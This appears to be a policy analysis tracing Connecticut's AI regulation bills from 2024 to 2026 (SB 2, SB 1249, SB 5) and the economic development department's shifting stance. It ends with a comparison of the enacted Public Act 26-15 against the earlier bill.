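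SB 1249 had the opposite weakness, because nobody could tell what the legislature was agreeing to. Section 2 allowed the department to propose a fairly harmless sandbox, such as one that suspended a reporting rule for a scheduling tool, or a riskier one that suspended a licensing requirement for software giving medical advice. The risk in approving section 2 was small, since the legislature would still have had to pass any new law that the plan needed. Companies would also have had to wait some time for any benefit.

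In May the Senate adopted the governor's approach. A second *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025), which the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research wrote after the Senate's amendments, describes a sandbox that the department only had to plan, in consultation with other commissioners. The Senate also removed the advisory board, the computing cluster and the symposium. It assigned the planning for technology transfer and the computer model to unpaid fellows of the state's academy of science and engineering. It kept the AI Academy and the working group, despite Gaul's objections.

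In 2026, O'Keefe supported another request for a plan, this time for a programme to help small businesses adopt AI, according to Hartford Business Journal's *Lawmakers consider bill to study AI program for small businesses*.

### Arguments over SB 1249, and its fate

Supporters of the governor's bill, SB 1249, argued that good data, early investment and room to experiment would attract AI companies, while existing consumer and discrimination law stayed in place. Chris Davis of CBIA praised its "actionable plan for a regulatory sandbox" and its investment in companies coming out of the state's universities and employers. The hospitals backed the bill in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *SB 1249, An Act Addressing Innovations In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and later that month asked for an exemption from SB 2's regulatory sections. None of the published testimony estimates how many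 companies or jobs SB 1249 would have brought.

In a letter on 28 March, the advocacy groups Consumer Federation of America, Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), TechEquity and Access Humboldt asked legislative leaders to reject SB 1249, the governor's bill, and to strengthen and pass SB 2. They argued that SB 1249 did little for residents whom AI tools were already harming, and that it gave technology companies public money and "regulatory safe spaces" while requiring almost nothing of them in return. EPIC (2025) added that the bill put no guardrails on consequential decisions.

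The groups were right on that central point, since nothing in SB 1249 would have required anyone to tell a job applicant that software had rejected her. Two of their other claims need qualifying. They described the investment as taxpayer money, but according to the fiscal note it was expected to come from Connecticut Innovations' own income. They also wrote that the bill relieved AI developers of nearly any responsibility, but it left developers' existing duties unchanged and added none.

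Part of the groups' complaint about developers should still have interested an economic development department. Under SB 1249, a Connecticut employer could not have blamed its hiring software for discrimination, but the software's developer would not have had to explain how it had tested for bias. SB 2 would have required the developer to disclose that information. On this point, SB 2 was arguably better for local businesses that buy AI from companies elsewhere.

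The General Law Committee had already approved SB 1249, the governor's bill, by 20 votes to 1 on 21 March, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research. It approved SB 2 the same day by 17 to 4. The Connecticut General Assembly's roll call shows that the committee's leaders, Maroney and Lemar, both voted for the governor's bill, so they evidently saw no need to choose between the two. SB 1249 went onto the Senate calendar as number 331 on 9 April, and the General Assembly's history of the bill lists no later action. The Senate did not vote on it, and it never became law as a separate bill.

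## What happened to the bill and to the department's position, 2024 to 2026

### 2024: the veto threat

Published accounts paraphrase the department's 2024 warnings. According to Government Technology, Representative David Rutigliano, a ranking Republican on the General Law Committee, said that April that the department and CBIA were urging lawmakers to avoid rules that might discourage companies from operating in Connecticut, a concern he shared. Lazzaro (2024) reported in *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out* that the department had also opposed the bill at a public hearing, warning that some of the rules could hinder early-stage businesses. O'Keefe's 2025 testimony about a chilling effect therefore repeated an earlier warning from the department.

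The committee had approved the 2024 bill 22 to 0 in March, so its Republicans had not yet turned against it. Speaker Ritter was a bigger obstacle. He told Maroney that he probably would not call a vote unless the bill met the Lamont administration's objections to its first seven sections, according to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections*. Amendments in mid-April left the rules for high-risk systems in place, according to CBIA's *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024). Days later, Maroney dropped the section on general-purpose models.

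Lamont was still not satisfied. His spokeswoman, Julia Bergman, said that discrimination in housing, employment and banking was already illegal, with or without AI, and that he hoped federal regulators or a group of states would act, News From The States reported. O'Keefe made similar arguments the next year. As a possible compromise, Rutigliano mentioned holding off on the full rules until surrounding states adopted similar laws. That would have addressed the objection that Connecticut should not act alone, but O'Keefe's published remarks do not mention the idea.

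The Senate passed the bill 24 to 12 on 24 April, with every Democrat in favour and every Republican against. Ritter then indicated that he might call it in the House unless the administration said outright that Lamont would veto it. Lamont said so in the last days of the session. He called the bill too much too soon and said he would rather work with other governors, though he supported a much smaller bill on deceptive election media and deepfake pornography. SB 2 died when the session ended at midnight on 8 May, and Newsday (2024) attributed its failure to the veto threat. The 24 Senate votes were exactly enough to override a veto, but the House never voted, so it is unknown whether the bill had enough support there to do the same.

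### 2025: a much narrower bill, and still no House vote

Maroney spent much of 14 May 2025 renegotiating the new SB 2. Lamont told reporters that he was "really cautious about the bill" and acknowledged that Maroney had been working with O'Keefe, among others, according to Government Technology's *Connecticut State Senate Passes State AI Regulations Bill*. Maroney reached a deal with Senate Republicans at about 9:30 p.m. The Senate passed the revised bill 32 to 4 shortly before midnight, with all 25 Democrats and seven of the 11 Republicans in favour.

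The deal removed most of what the department had opposed. The Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of the amended bill lists the deletions, including the duty of reasonable care, the duties of developers and integrators, and the sections on general-purpose models and synthetic content. Deployers would no longer have needed a risk programme or annual impact assessments. They would still have had to tell people before using a high-risk system to make a decision about them, explain a decision that went against them, and let them correct wrong data and appeal on that basis.

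Hospitals, health plans and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law became exempt from these disclosure rules. The amended definition of a consequential decision also left out insurance and health care. Trinity Health, which owns six hospitals in the region, had asked for a health care exemption in February, so that change has an obvious source outside the department.

Removing the provisions on algorithmic discrimination caused more anger than any other deletion. It ended the duty to look for discrimination and prevent it, though it did not make any discrimination legal. The state was left relying on existing law, as O'Keefe had recommended. Senator Gary Winfield, a New Haven Democrat and member of the Black and Puerto Rican Caucus, voted for the bill but said it had "a glaring hole in it", according to CT Mirror (2025). Maroney apologised to him on the Senate floor.

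The Senate's changes would also have added to the department's duties by requiring O'Keefe to hire a consortium of Connecticut universities and companies to plan an AI safety institute. The institute would have set standards for applying AI safely and provided data and tools for testing systems.

Lamont sounded more open the next morning. He thanked Maroney, asked for time to read the bill and said "I can be instructed", but he still worried about Connecticut being the first state in the region to regulate AI. Ritter said he tended to agree, because the state was too small to go first. The House did not take up the bill before the session ended on 4 June. CT Mirror (2025) and Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Trump's Push to Ban State Level AI Regulation* (2025) both attributed this to another veto threat from Lamont.

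Parts of SB 2 became law that year through other bills. The budget provided $500,000 for an online AI academy and made it a crime to share synthetic intimate images without consent. A privacy law, SB 1295, gave people the right to opt out of automated systems that use their personal data for significant decisions, and to question such decisions. In housing cases, they could also correct inaccurate information and have the decision reconsidered. These rights overlap with part of section 4 of SB 2, so Lamont did not resist every rule about automated decisions.

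O'Keefe and Lamont both spoke at a Hartford Business Journal forum on 24 June. Krechevsky (2025) reports in *At HBJ event, Lamont, Dem, GOP leaders express skepticism on AI regulation* that they expressed concern about Connecticut being at the forefront of AI regulation, but he quotes neither of them on this. He quotes Ritter joking, "Are we going to regulate the moon next?" Ritter and the Senate's Republican leader, Stephen Harding, both doubted that a comprehensive bill could pass in future. In July, Krechevsky's follow-up, *At HBJ forum, Lamont, legislative leaders debate CT's struggling health insurance market* (2025), cited impact assessments as one of businesses' worries about SB 2, although the Senate had removed the assessments from the bill in May.

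### 2026: SB 5 and the governor's bills

Maroney changed his approach in 2026. At a February technology summit, which CBIA organised with the department's Office of Innovation, he said that legislators were moving from broad frameworks to targeted rules. O'Keefe also spoke. In the remarks quoted in CBIA's *Balancing AI Innovation, Regulation* (2026), he compared AI to the printing press and the steam engine and predicted "economic dislocation" followed by growth, but did not discuss regulation.

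The General Law Committee heard Maroney's new bill, SB 5, on 4 March. The draft regulated AI in employment decisions, companion chatbots and the developers of the most powerful models, and it created an AI Policy Office inside O'Keefe's department. WSHU's *CT lawmakers consider AI regulation, online safety bills* (2026) paraphrases O'Keefe as telling the committee that the bill would strengthen AI governance and attract innovation. The Connecticut General Assembly's committee report on *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) records his support for the policy office, the AI Academy, a programme of cooperation on AI and new planning requirements, and his warning that the governor's budget did not cover several of these. It records no opinion from him on the duties for private companies.

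The committee heard SB 86, Lamont's own AI bill, the same day. It called for a sandbox plan and the release of state data, as SB 1249 had the year before, but added substantial duties for companies that offer companion chatbots, such as disclosing that the chatbot is not human and having a protocol for users who mention suicide. The hospitals supported SB 86 and opposed SB 5, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Connecticut Lawmakers Consider AI-Related Bills* (2026).

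Lamont and Maroney then made a deal. CT Mirror (2026) reports that SB 5 included parts of SB 86 and of another bill from the governor, HB 5037, including the sandbox and rules on young people's use of social media. The Senate passed the combined bill on 21 April, again by 32 votes to 4, and the House passed it on 1 May by 131 to 17. Rutigliano, who had relayed the department's warnings in 2024, told the House, "This isn't overbearing, we're not stifling innovation."

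Lamont signed the bill on 27 May 2026, according to both the act and the Connecticut General Assembly's bill history for *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). On 3 June, WSHU's *CT passes new AI law adding regulations on chatbots, social media* (2026) reported on a ceremony in Hartford that followed the signing.

### Public Act 26-15 compared with sections 1–10

The table compares the February 2025 version of SB 2 with the Connecticut General Assembly's enacted text of *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026).

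| | Sections 1–10 of SB 2 | Public Act 26-15 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Eight areas, including jobs, lending, housing and health care | Employment only, including hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal |
| Developers | Reasonable care, documentation, a public summary and reports of discrimination | Must give employers the information they need for their notices |
| Integrators | Reasonable care and a contract with the developer | No equivalent |
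| Deployers' internal duties | Reasonable care, a risk programme and yearly impact assessments | No equivalent for private companies |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes, with the product's name and the kinds and sources of personal data |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data and a limited appeal | No equivalent |
| General-purpose models | Technical documentation and a copyright policy | No equivalent, but a working group must propose legislation |
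| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Any system meant to interact with consumers | Hiring and workplace tools, and companion chatbots |
| Marking synthetic content | Developers of systems that produce it | Producers of systems with more than one million monthly users |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only, with 60 days to fix violations in the first year where possible | Attorney general only for these duties, with an optional 60 days for hiring violations up to the end of 2027 |

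Law firms have disagreed about whether the act requires risk assessments. It does not require them from private companies. Section 38 requires state agencies that acquire AI technology to publish an impact assessment at least 60 days before using the technology. Section 33 sets up a pilot programme, voluntary for developers, in which outside organisations will check AI models against safety standards.

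The act includes a narrower version of the governor's clause from SB 1249. An employer accused of discrimination cannot use its hiring software as a defence, though the human rights commission or a court may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias. The act omits the 2025 exception for chatbots. It also includes the release of state data and the sandbox plan, so three of SB 1249's four sections became law in some form. The investment fund is not in the act.

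In other areas the act goes further than SB 2 did. Operators of companion chatbots must try to detect users at risk of suicide and refer them to help, and must take steps to stop chatbots from forming romantic bonds with children. Companies that train the largest models may not punish employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic risk, although the maximum civil penalty is only $1,000 per violation. Social media platforms will need a parent's consent before showing most personalised feeds to a child. Employers that must give federal notice of mass layoffs must also say whether AI or another technological change was a reason.

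### What the department got, and when the rules start

The AI Policy Office was dropped from the bill. The committee approved a rewritten bill on 16 March, and its summary of that version already omits the office and includes a sandbox instead. That version kept the cooperation programme in the department, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2026), but the enacted law gives it to the Office of Higher Education.

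The department still has to plan the sandbox. The act requires it to ask other states with sandboxes about a shared programme, which would let a company test a product in more than one state. That fits O'Keefe's preference for regional action. The section does not take effect until July 2027, and the department's recommendations are due by January 2028, two years after the deadline in SB 1249.

The department must also include AI, quantum computing and advanced manufacturing in its next economic development plan. A committee within the department has until July 2027 to develop AI training programmes with colleges and other providers.

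By early December 2026, several of the rules for companies were in force, including those on AI subscriptions, whistleblowers, synthetic content and layoff notices. The rule against using software as a defence to a job discrimination complaint was also in force. The chatbot rules start on 1 January 2027 and the social media rules a year later.

The hiring notices, the act's closest equivalent to SB 2's main duties, apply to technology that an employer deploys on or after 1 October 2027. The act defines "deploy" as putting the technology into use, so an employer might argue that software it installed earlier is exempt. The attorney general could reply that each new decision is a new use. Until the notices begin, nobody can observe whether they drive employers or software companies away.

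### Did the department change its mind?

O'Keefe's tone changed. In 2025 the committee recorded his attack on the regulatory sections. The 2026 committee report mentions no similar attack on SB 5's duties, and it probably would have if he had made one. The draft he praised was also stricter in some respects than the final law. For example, WSHU reported that the draft would have given job applicants a right to appeal if they suspected discrimination.

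But on record he supported only the same kinds of measures as in 2025 (training, planning and promotion of the industry) and a new office for his own department. He could support all of these without changing his mind about regulating private companies. He said nothing about the other sections. He may have accepted them, or left them to the negotiations between Lamont and Maroney.

Changes to the bill explain more of the shift in the department's position. By 2026 the bill no longer included the duty of reasonable care or the private impact assessments, and its decision rules covered one area of life instead of eight. But most of that had happened by May 2025, and the administration still resisted. Maroney then dropped the remaining rules on lending, housing, education and other services. He also dropped the provisions for explanations and appeals, and employers got another year to prepare.

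Lamont also changed his position. His 2025 AI bill required very little of technology companies, but in 2026 he proposed rules for chatbots himself and made protecting children a priority. By then more states had passed AI laws, which weakened the argument against Connecticut acting alone. The most likely explanation for the shift is that Maroney gave up most of the rules the department had opposed, while Lamont accepted rules on different harms.

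### Who stopped SB 2?

Lamont and Ritter, not the department, had the power to stop the bill. Ritter wanted the administration's agreement in 2024, and the House voted in 2026 only after Lamont had reached a deal with Maroney. Ritter also had his own doubts, so winning over O'Keefe in 2025 might not have been enough to pass the bill.

The department's role is hard to separate from Lamont's. O'Keefe was his top economic adviser, and CT Mirror reported in February 2025 that O'Keefe and Maroney had "consulted and sparred" over AI for more than a year. O'Keefe may well have shaped the governor's view and the wording of the bill in those talks. But Lamont, a former businessman, was already giving the same reasons in 2024 and might have opposed SB 2 without the department's advice.

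Senate Republicans had the clearest influence on the deletions of May 2025, because Maroney made them in the deal that won Republican votes. He did not need those votes to pass the bill in the Senate, where Democrats held 25 of the 36 seats. Bipartisan support was probably more useful for persuading Governor Lamont and the House, so Lamont's resistance had some influence on the deal too.

Business groups made many of the same arguments as the department, and CBIA worked with it on the 2026 summit. The Consumer Technology Association, a national trade group, had also lobbied hard against the 2024 bill. Because so many opponents asked for similar things, particular deletions can rarely be traced to O'Keefe. His department evidently had limited influence over the final text of SB 5, since both the policy office and the cooperation programme that he had publicly supported were dropped. Cost may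 have been the reason, as he had told the committee that the governor's budget did not fund several of the bill's initiatives.
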